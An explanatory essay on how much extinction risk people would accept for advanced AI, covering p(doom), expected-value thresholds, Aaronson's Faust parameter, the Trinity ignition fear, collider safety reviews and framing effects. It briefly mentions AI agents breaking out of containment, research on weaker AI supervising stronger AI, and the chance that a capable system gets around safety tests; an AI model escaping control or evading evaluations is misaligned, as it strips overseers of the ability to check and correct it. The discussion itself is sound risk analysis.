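# Would You Build It at a 10% Risk of Extinction? Threshold Thought Experiments in the AI Debate

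## What the question asks

A threshold thought experiment is a question about how large a risk of human extinction anyone should accept in return for a new technology. In the simplest version, a developer can build a machine that has a 90% chance of bringing great benefits and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Should the developer build it? In another common version, the person answering says how high the chance of killing everyone would have to be for building the machine to be wrong.

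Such questions are older than the AI debate. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of this kind during the atomic bomb project. AI has made them pressing because some of the people building it now say the risk of extinction is not small. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, took the stir over that remark as a sign that the insiders' term "p(doom)" had gone mainstream. Short for "probability of doom", it means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

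A threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an actor would still go ahead. Evidence about how AI systems behave should change an actor's p(doom), but it gives no reason by itself to change their threshold, which depends on how much they want the benefit and how bad they think the loss would be. An actor deciding whether to build a real machine needs both numbers, and would go ahead only if their p(doom) were no higher than their threshold.

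Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, recently told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable". He added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". This is a serious problem for p(doom), but the thought experiment avoids it because the questioner stipulates the odds. Two people who disagree wildly about the facts can still find out whether they would take the same gamble. To apply the answer to an actual machine, though, either of them would need to estimate the real risk.

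### The five parts

Anyone who poses the question has to specify five things: an actor who makes the choice, an act the actor may perform or refrain from, a probability of catastrophe, a benefit if the catastrophe does not happen, and a baseline. The baseline is what happens if nobody builds the technology, including the deaths and dangers that continue without it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a small case in which all five are easy to identify. A passenger is in a taxi with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver has asked permission, so the passenger is the actor and the act is saying yes. The stated probability is 1%, the benefit is five minutes saved,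 and the baseline is a short wait beside the canal. Häggström expects every sane passenger to decline.

Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had reliable odds for the release, the possible gains and losses were both vastly greater, and Altman had not asked eight billion people for their permission. Häggström thinks all of this calls for even more restraint than the taxi driver owes his passengers. His case is strong on the odds and the missing permission. The larger stakes less obviously call for restraint, because the possible gains are larger too. The taxi case is easy because five minutes matter so little compared with four lives, but a machine that ended most disease would be a substantial benefit.

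The opening question about the 10% machine is much less complete than the taxi case. "A developer" might be one company among several, a government, or humanity acting together. "Build" might mean training a system in a laboratory or releasing it to the public. The "great" benefits could be anything from faster economic growth to the end of ageing. The question also omits what happens if the machine isn't built, so each person who answers has to assume a baseline. Someone who assumes ordinary life will continue in comfort will weigh the gamble differently from someone who assumes a nuclear war or a pandemic is coming, and they may then argue about their attitudes to risk when they disagree only about what would happen without the machine.

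### What an expected-value chooser would do

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The simplest version counts lives. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths in expectation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could cut the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. By the same arithmetic, the 10% machine would cause 800 million deaths in expectation.

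Häggström gives his figure of 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists dispute the practice of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. This dispute matters for thresholds near one in a million but has little bearing on a 10% gamble, since 10% is an everyday probability, slightly lower than that of throwing three heads in a row.

A count of deaths covers only one side of the choice, though. To compare building with not building, the chooser has to put a value on three outcomes: extinction, success and the baseline. Set extinction at zero. Write *p* for the probability of extinction, *V* for the value if the machine works out well, and *B* for the value of the baseline. Building then has an expected value of

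(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × 0 = (1 − *p*) × *V*

and not building has the value *B*. Someone who cares only about expected value should therefore proceed if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *B*. Rearranged, the condition is that *p* must be less than 1 − *B*/*V*, and the quantity on the right is that person's threshold.

Suppose the baseline is worth 100 units and success would be worth 150. At a 10% risk, building has an expected value of 0.9 × 150 = 135, which is more than 100, so someone who maximizes expected value would build. They would do the same at any risk below 33%. If success were worth only 105, building at a 10% risk would have an expected value of 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, and they would not build.

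| Value if it goes well (baseline = 100) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 102 | 2% |
| 105 | 5% |
| 111 | 10% |
| 150 | 33% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

By expected value, then, the 10% machine is worth building if success would be more than about 11% better than the baseline. That is a low threshold for a technology whose admirers expect it to transform human life. The last rows of the table are harder to accept, because they imply that a person who thinks success would make the world ten times as good should build the machine even at an 89% chance of killing everyone. Most people would refuse. They can explain this by rejecting expected value as a guide to gambles of this size, or they can accept it and deny that any machine could make the world ten times as good, however much wealth or knowledge it brought.

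The taxi example is at the other end of the scale. For a passenger who has 40 years left to live and values all time equally, gaining five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most about one in four million. The driver's offer carries a risk about 40,000 times higher.

The baseline needs to be specified as carefully as the benefit, because it also affects the threshold. Suppose that without the machine there is a 5% chance of extinction from some other cause, and that a successful machine would remove it. The baseline then drops from 100 to 95. If success is worth 105, the threshold doubles from just under 5% to about 9.5%, even though the machine and the chooser's values haven't changed.

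Setting "doom" equal to zero is also a choice. Zero suits extinction, but the wider category of existential catastrophe also includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. An outcome with survivors may be worth something, or may be worse than nothing, so it needs its own term in the sum. If half of the 10% risk were of a future worth 40 units and the other half were of extinction, building the machine whose success is worth 105 would have an expected value of 94.5 + 0.05 × 40 = 96.5, which is still below 100, but by less.

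### Risk taken once and risk taken every year

The 10% machine carries a one-off risk: somebody switches it on, and everyone either dies or does not. Other dangers return each year, and an annual risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%, so the total risk is about 33%. Adding up the forty 1% rists would give 40%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

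Hubinger's figure shows how much the period matters. A 10% risk over a decade, spread evenly, is a little over 1% a year. The same rate over 40 years comes to 34%. A person who would accept 10% in total over 40 years can accept only about 0.26% a year. "I would accept 1%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the risk is taken once or every year.

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each year. If most of the danger comes in the first few years after a powerful system appears, and humanity survives and learns to control it, the total risk stays close to the risk from those years, but it keeps rising if each new system brings a new danger.

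### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The best-known threshold in the AI debate comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had declared its love to a reporter, and critics were calling for a halt to the whole technology. Aaronson disagreed, at least for the time being, largely because he was curious about what later models might discover, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the true quantum theory of gravity. He would not want those answers if the whole human race died immediately afterwards, but he would accept some risk to get them. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. He said his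 own might be as high as 0.02.

This threshold concerns an unusually specific benefit, knowledge, with no mention of cures or wealth. Häggström later applied the term to the risk a person would tolerate from AI development in general, which is a broader trade.

The second commenter under the post used the Faust parameter correctly. The commenter could not see how anyone might reasonably put the probability of AI doom below about 0.3, and pointed out that someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 and an estimate of 0.3 should oppose the technology. Aaronson had given only the risk he would accept, so the commenter asked him for an explicit estimate of the probability of doom.

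Other readers mistook the risk Aaronson would accept for his estimate of the risk. In his next post on the subject, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he reported that some people thought he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 2%, though he had never said so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had asked him why he believed the figure was "merely" 2%.

After separating the two numbers, Aaronson gave an estimate, which was also about 2%. It was specifically the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity. He thought the race was about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution.

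Because Aaronson's estimate of the risk and the limit he would accept were both 2%, the confusion between them was very hard to undo, but they play different roles in his reasoning. On their own, the two figures would leave him undecided. He leaned towards going ahead because AI might also prevent a catastrophe, a possibility that belongs to the benefit and the baseline. He already thought that, even without AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe within the century was much higher than 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change or ecological collapse. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, the two chances roughly cancel, and its other benefits can decide the question. A reader might share his threshold but reject his estimate of the chance that AI would prevent extinction.

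By December 2023 critics were attacking the 2% as too low. Aaronson replied in *On being wrong about AI*, joking that he had taken the geometric mean of the figure his rationalist friends thought sane (about 50%) and the one all his other friends thought sane (about 0.1%), so that both camps would sneer at him equally. His serious answer was that the 2% covered only the classic scenario in which a superhuman machine pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, at humanity's expense. He gave a much higher probability to existential catastrophes in which AI was causally involved in any way, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything.

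Two people's p(doom) figures are comparable only if both refer to the same outcome, period and conditions. Gowers, for example, counts only extinction by AI, while Aaronson's higher figure would include a nuclear war in which AI played some part. Two people who give figures of 2% and 30% may assign the same probability to every possible future and disagree only about which futures count as doom.

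Aaronson has since become much more worried. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of containment and AI had helped to solve the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilization, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had been right. Speaking that October, he put the probability of doom at 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice his Faust parameter of 2023. But the range includes catastrophes in which AI is only one cause among several, and some of those might have happened without it. That part of the danger belongs in the baseline, and only the risk added by building the machine should be compared with a threshold. His higher estimate therefore does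 not imply that he should now refuse the bargain.

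## Earlier cases: the Trinity test and particle colliders

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make light nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, visited his superior Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Compton later recalled that both men wanted further experiments to confirm that a runaway reaction could not happen.

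### Whether the air could burn

Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release a large amount of energy. But nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they react only at enormous temperatures, and a chain reaction would have to keep the surrounding air that hot. This is difficult because some of the energy passes to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays that escape through the air. The atmosphere can burn only if fusion produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

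Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, any two nuclei that touched would react. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), fusion at 11 billion kelvin would supply only a thousandth of the energy lost. Real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees. The margin narrows at temperatures above 11 billion kelvin, but reaching them would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, X-rays would drain further energy from the electrons through Compton scattering.

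The 1946 report is less confident at its end than at its beginning. It allows a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than it had considered. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report also called for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator and took the missing measurements. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, so the true safety margin was wider.

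The Trinity test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, a year before the date of the written report. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, always insisted that the physicists had settled the question of ignition beforehand. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it never crossed his mind as he watched the test. He had worried that the bomb would fizzle. Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded. They write that without data on the relevant reactions, nobody could yet call ignition impossible.

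### Three chances in a million

The numerical limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not have gone ahead if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would vaporize the earth. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower and the project continued.

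It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, because the 1946 report compares a rate of gain with a rate of loss, and no probability can be derived from it. Kent was puzzled and asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had been blunter in the 1970s, when he responded to the radiation physicist Horace Dudley, who had revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

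It is uncertain whether Compton said it. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in his 1956 memoir. Kent thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, because Buck's article made him look like a man who had gambled with the future of humanity and, so far as Kent knows, he never corrected it. That is a fair inference about what Compton said in the 1950s, but it is much weaker evidence that he applied such a rule during the war. Ball, Horgan and Yiu all trace the number to Buck's article, and none of them cites a wartime document that contains it.

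Teller's recollections suggest how such a number might have arisen. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that later measurements and calculations had raised the physicists' "assurance of one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He seems to have used both phrases to mean "extremely unlikely", and Compton may have done the same.

The figure has changed in later retellings. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

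If the limit of three in a million was genuine, it allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. The Second World War killed far more than that on an average day. If Compton had counted only the people then alive, and had expected the bomb to shorten the war by even a few days, he should have accepted a higher risk. A limit as strict as his makes sense if he thought extinction was much worse than the sum of the deaths in it. In Buck's article, Compton says he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk the end of mankind, which supports this reading but, taken literally, implies a threshold of zero.

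The remark also uses a Nazi victory as its baseline. That was a reasonable fear in 1942, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. By then, the Allies faced a longer war against Japan if they went without the bomb. A threshold chosen with Hitler in mind should have fallen once he was beaten, because the benefit of going ahead had shrunk.

### What the collider reviews computed

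In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader wrote to a magazine raising the possibility that the collider would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but his reply seems to have started a new fear, about strangelets, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

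A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review this and other disaster scenarios.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. A strangelet disaster would require several separate conditions, and the reviewers had reasons to doubt each one. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays, which are fast particles and nuclei from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei alone, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, hit iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second. That comes to some 10²⁸ collisions over the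 Moon's lifetime, and none has destroyed it.

If *N* natural collisions have done no harm, the chance of harm in any one of them is unlikely to be much more than 1 in *N*. The reviewers expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so its total risk should be no more than roughly 2 × 10¹¹ divided by *N*. They applied this to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe from which such a collapse could already have reached us, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

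Strangelets are a harder case because natural collisions differ from those in a collider. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary Moon, so the debris keeps moving at high speed and might break up before doing any damage. In a collider, the beams meet head-on and can leave the debris almost at rest. The reviewers' revised upper bounds on the risk from ten years of running ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic they were about such differences.

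Dar, De Rujula and Heinz argued in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that dangerous strangelets formed in interstellar space would end up inside new stars and destroy them in events resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the three physicists put an upper bound of one in 50 million on the risk. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". But as Jaffe and colleagues pointed out, this argument fails if strangelets decay too soon to reach a star yet live long enough to do harm on Earth.

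The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, went through a similar review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and 10³¹ across the visible universe. Speed was again a problem, because a stable, uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Those stars have survived, so any such black holes must be harmless or nonexistent.

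Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a weakness in arguments from survival. Observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so they will always find their own planet intact, however common such disasters are. This especially weakens the bound on vacuum decay, because no observer would survive it. The evidence from distant stars is stronger, since astronomers could see those stars being destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to avoid the problem and arrived at a limit of one natural planet-destroying catastrophe per billion years. They then derived a bound for accelerators of one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small". *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the derivation.

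### How low is low enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that even if every bound on the risk was correct, nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. Physicists and administrators had called the bounds reassuring without comparing them with any limit agreed beforehand.

To show what the reassuring numbers allowed, he multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion.

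| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Deaths in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious bound by Jaffe and colleagues, for ten years | 1 in 100,000 | up to 60,000 |
| Main bound by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, for ten years | 1 in 50 million | up to 120 |
| Least cautious bound by Jaffe and colleagues, for ten years | 1 in 50 billion | up to 0.12 |
| Limit that Kent derived from radiation policy, for one year | 1 in a million billion | 0.000006 |

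Few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. The most cautious Brookhaven bound, one in 100,000, is also higher than the wartime limit Buck attributed to Compton.

Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists interpreted their own numbers. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had written that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At that bound, a risk of one in 50 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review described the same bound as 100 million times lower than safety required, but 100 million times that bound is a probability of 2, which is impossible. The reviewers had also written that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

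After Kent's criticism, they removed these remarks and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent thought this response was scientifically adequate, but he found the politics troubling. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek reauthorisation.

He based his own proposed limit on established policy on radiation hazards. He calculated that, to be consistent with that policy, the risk could be no more than 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even on assumptions that tolerated a good deal of risk and placed no value on future generations. The bound from supernovae is two million times that limit.

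The table makes the colliders look worse than they were, as Kent warned, because a bound is only the upper limit of the risk, and the actual risk may be far lower or zero. "Up to 120 deaths" means that the evidence from supernovae, taken alone, cannot exclude a risk of that size. The Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical arguments, which they thought sufficient without the evidence from the Moon. Kent allowed that this position might be defensible, but the laboratory had publicised a different argument. Relying on theory also leaves his question open, because a theoretical argument can be mistaken, and someone still has to decide how small the chance of a mistake must be. He wanted the limit on acceptable risk settled well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

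### Trinity in the AI debate

Engels and colleagues at MIT, including Tegmark, use the term "Compton constant", named after Compton, for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They studied games in which a weaker AI system tries to supervise a stronger one. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess, where that gap would make it a ten-to-one favourite, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They consider these games too simple for estimating the Compton constant, but hope to estimate it with more realistic tests.

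They also considered developers who have to pass the same test repeatedly. If the Compton constant is 10% and developers make a new attempt every year, the chance that they are still in control falls to one half after about six and a half years.

Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate the Compton constant themselves. In remarks reported in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he argued that it is not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". His own calculation gave 90%. He also wants several companies to agree on a method, because he thinks a shared result would create political pressure for safety.

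The name "Compton constant" can confuse readers, because the constant is an estimate, like p(doom), while the three in a million that Compton reportedly used was a threshold. Aaronson's 2% caused a similar confusion. A company that published a constant of 5% would be more open than one that published nothing, but it would not have said whether 5% was acceptable, so Kent's complaint against Brookhaven would still apply.

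A thought experiment on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, asks the reader to imagine being a senior Manhattan Project scientist in April 1945, with access to President Truman. Germany is nearly beaten, and Japan will eventually lose with or without the bomb. A colleague warns that the test in July might ignite the atmosphere. The reader picks whichever odds seem most interesting (0.01%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or near certainty), then decides whether to resign, what to tell the president and whether to call for a halt.

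One respondent would try to convince other physicists, then the generals, then the politicians, whichever of these odds applied. That is consistent with Compton's reported limit, since even the lowest option is more than 30 times that limit. Another objected that the real physicists had strong evidence that the risk was far below 0.01%. The author then narrowed the question to a chance small enough to weigh against millions of deaths in an invasion of Japan, or against losing an arms race with the Soviet Union. Both additions concern what would happen without the bomb, and they make refusal harder. If the Soviet Union was going to test a bomb anyway, an American refusal would only postpone the danger, unless the two countries could agree on a ban.

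The comparison with AI is apt in several respects. The warning came from inside the project, from people who wanted it to succeed. A handful of scientists judged the risk in secret on behalf of everyone else, and the public heard little of it until Buck's article appeared 14 years after the test. A mistake would have been irreversible. If the reported limit is even roughly what Compton thought, the discussion has moved a long way since then, as the 10% in the usual AI question is more than 30,000 times higher.

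The analogy with AI breaks down because AI developers can't reach an answer the way the physicists did. The Trinity physicists could reduce the danger to a comparison between two rates, overstate the risk in every uncertain quantity, and still find a large margin of safety. The collider reviewers could point to billions of years of natural collisions. AI developers have no theory that predicts how capable a system must be to escape control, and superhuman machines have no natural precedent. Developers can test the systems they have, but a more capable system may behave differently, possibly by getting around the tests.

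The bomb designers had a theory but could still be wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens an essay on the risks of superintelligence with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had overlooked a reaction, the same kind of gap that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had conceded in their own work. An error by a factor of two and a half would not have used up a thousandfold safety margin, but nobody can yet say how large the margin is for AI.

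Trinity did not settle the question of ignition, although the LessWrong exercise assumes that a single explosion would. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear persisted throughout the weapons programme because each more powerful bomb reduced the estimated safety margin, and underwater tests involved denser material with more hydrogen. The physicists had to repeat the argument as the bombs grew. AI developers likewise have to reassess the risk with each more capable model, but they lack comparable equations for doing so.

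## Wording the choice, and how wording changes the answer

When Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air, his colleagues knew which disaster he meant and that a single explosion would either cause it or not. The question "Would you build AI at a 10% risk of doom?" is much vaguer, so two people who both answer no can be refusing quite different things.

### What the questioner has to fix

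Most versions of the question include a probability and some benefit. Questioners more often forget these details:

- Which outcomes count as doom? Extinction is clear enough. But an AI might take control without bloodshed, stop humans from ever settling space, and make everyone alive much richer. Some people would call this a catastrophe and others would vote for it.
- Over what period? If a machine has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a year, an 80-year-old and an 8-year-old both stand to lose the rest of their lives. If the same 10% covers a whole century, the 80-year-old will probably be dead before most of the danger arrives.
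- Conditional on what? The figure might be the chance of extinction if somebody builds the machine, or the chance overall, allowing for the possibility that nobody does. It might also assume that the builders take certain precautions.
- Compared with what baseline? The person answering needs to know how long people would live without the machine, and how likely humanity would be to destroy itself in some other way.
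- For whose benefit? The gains might go to a company's shareholders, to everyone alive, or mostly to people not yet born.
- Is waiting allowed? Choosing between now and never is different from choosing between now and ten years from now.

Even professional surveys differ on these details. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participating researcher answered one of three questions about extinction. The first was about future AI advances in general, the second was only about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. All three counted "permanent and severe disempowerment" alongside extinction.

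Leaving out the condition "if it is built" can reverse a decision. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and there is an even chance that somebody builds one this century. The overall probability of extinction by superintelligence this century is then 5%. A government that accepts risks of up to 7% might conclude from the 5% figure that building is acceptable, even though building would carry a 10% risk, which is over its limit.

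Leaving out the option to wait can also change the answer. Consider again the machine with a 10% risk, where the baseline is worth 100 units and success is worth 150. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 150, or 135, which beats never building it. Now suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 2%, but the delay would lower the value of success to 145 because some people would die before the benefits arrived. Waiting is worth 0.98 × 145, or about 142, so it is the best choice, even though the present risk is far below the chooser's threshold of 33%. Someone can therefore say yes to a now-or-never question and still think it better to wait when that is possible.

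A version that fills in the gaps might read as follows. The world's governments, acting together, can either allow one superintelligent system to start operating this year or ban such systems permanently. If they allow it, there is a 10% chance that it kills every human being within a year. Otherwise it cures most diseases, everyone shares in the gains, and people remain in charge. If they ban such systems, medicine improves at its present pace and there is a 1% chance of extinction from other causes this century. Should they allow the system?

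This version is much less memorable than the short one, and no real government faces such a clear-cut choice. But it gives two people who disagree a way to find out why.

### The taxi, the aeroplane and the button

Most people who pose the question use a comparison instead, and each comparison fills in the missing details in its own way.

| Version | Risk | If it goes well | If the chooser refuses | Who chooses |
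|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi jumping a bridge | 1% | Five minutes saved | A short wait | The passengers |
| Unsafe aeroplane | 10% | A journey | Another plane, or a day at home | Each passenger |
| Russian roulette | 1 in 6 with an ordinary revolver | Nothing, or a prize | A normal life | The player |
| Heart surgery | High, but all at once | Many years in better health | Several months of life | The patient |
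| Utopia button | 10% | Cures, long life and wealth for all | Unstated | Sometimes one person, sometimes a world vote |

Häggström's taxi is the easiest case. The bridge will soon come down again, so he would lose almost nothing by waiting. The case is a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to release a model this month or spend longer testing it. Häggström would accept some gambles with other people's lives. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰, since he takes bigger risks whenever he crosses a street.

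The taxi is a poor comparison for the choice between building superintelligence and never building it, because far more than five minutes would be at stake. Suppose one of the four people in the car is having a heart attack, the driver is heading for the hospital, and the patient has a 50% chance of surviving if the driver waits for the bridge. On a simple count of lives, jumping is worth the 1% risk to everyone if getting there sooner would raise the patient's chance to 54%. Many people would still hesitate, but they could no longer call the driver mad.

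The aeroplane analogy became popular after Evan Hubinger's remark about a 10% risk of extinction reached the general public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to picture themselves on a plane that is about to take off. Boeing's head of safety tells them that the company's next generation of planes carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that its engineers haven't yet worked out how to prevent one.

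The argument for comparing AI with aviation is that aviation shows what people demand of a dangerous technology once they take safety seriously. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an American standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A 10% risk of such a failure on a ten-hour flight would be about ten million times what the standard allows.

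A defender of AI development can reply that passengers insist on such low risks partly because they lose little by refusing to fly. They can take another plane or stay at home, and all they miss is a journey. The Axios version is also unclear about the unit of risk. Its 10% applies to a whole generation of aircraft, but a reader who imagines being about to take off will naturally apply it to the flight. Regulators specify the unit. In the UK, the limits for nuclear power are per plant per year, and a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

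In one respect, though, the aeroplane comparison is too favourable to AI developers, because a nervous passenger can get off the plane, but nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction.

The utopia button poses the choice without an analogy. Pressing the button has a 90% chance of bringing about a utopia and a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In a version that circulates online, people worldwide vote on the choice, and the builders proceed only if a majority agrees. In the utopia, every disease has a cure, people live as long as they want, and everyone is wealthier than the richest person today.

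The button has the advantage of presenting the actual trade without any associations from guns or hospitals. But it also favours building by assuming that the benefits reach everyone, that there are no rival builders and, in the voting version, that most people have consented. It leaves out outcomes between paradise and extinction, such as a rich world under a permanent dictatorship. The biggest omission is what happens if people vote no.

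### The same 10%, opposite answers

Writers including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have likened developing advanced AI to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects this comparison, one of the most common, because of the baseline. He proposes a patient with severe heart disease instead. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly grows. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but success would bring many more years in better health.

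Pulling the trigger of a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet carries a 10% risk of death, and the operation can carry the same risk. The player is healthy and has 40 years left, while the patient has one year left without the operation and ten if it succeeds.

| | Roulette | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Years left after refusing | 40 | 1 |
| Years left if the gamble succeeds | 40 | 10 |
| Expected years at a 10% risk | 36 | 9 |
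| Highest risk worth taking, counting years alone | 0% | 90% |

The player loses four years on average and the patient gains eight. Neither has an unusual attitude to risk, and they could be the same person at different ages. Their answers differ because a player who refuses keeps everything, while a patient who refuses is left with very little.

The images may also influence people, since a revolver suggests recklessness and a surgeon suggests care. Swapping the images removes that influence. If the dying patient could get a cure only by pulling the trigger of the ten-chamber revolver, pulling it would still raise their life expectancy. A healthy person who let a surgeon perform a pointless operation with a 10% death rate would be taking the same risk as someone playing roulette with that revolver. A small change in how long the patient could expect to live without surgery can also reverse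 the decision. If that were nine and a half years, the operation's average of nine would no longer be worth it.

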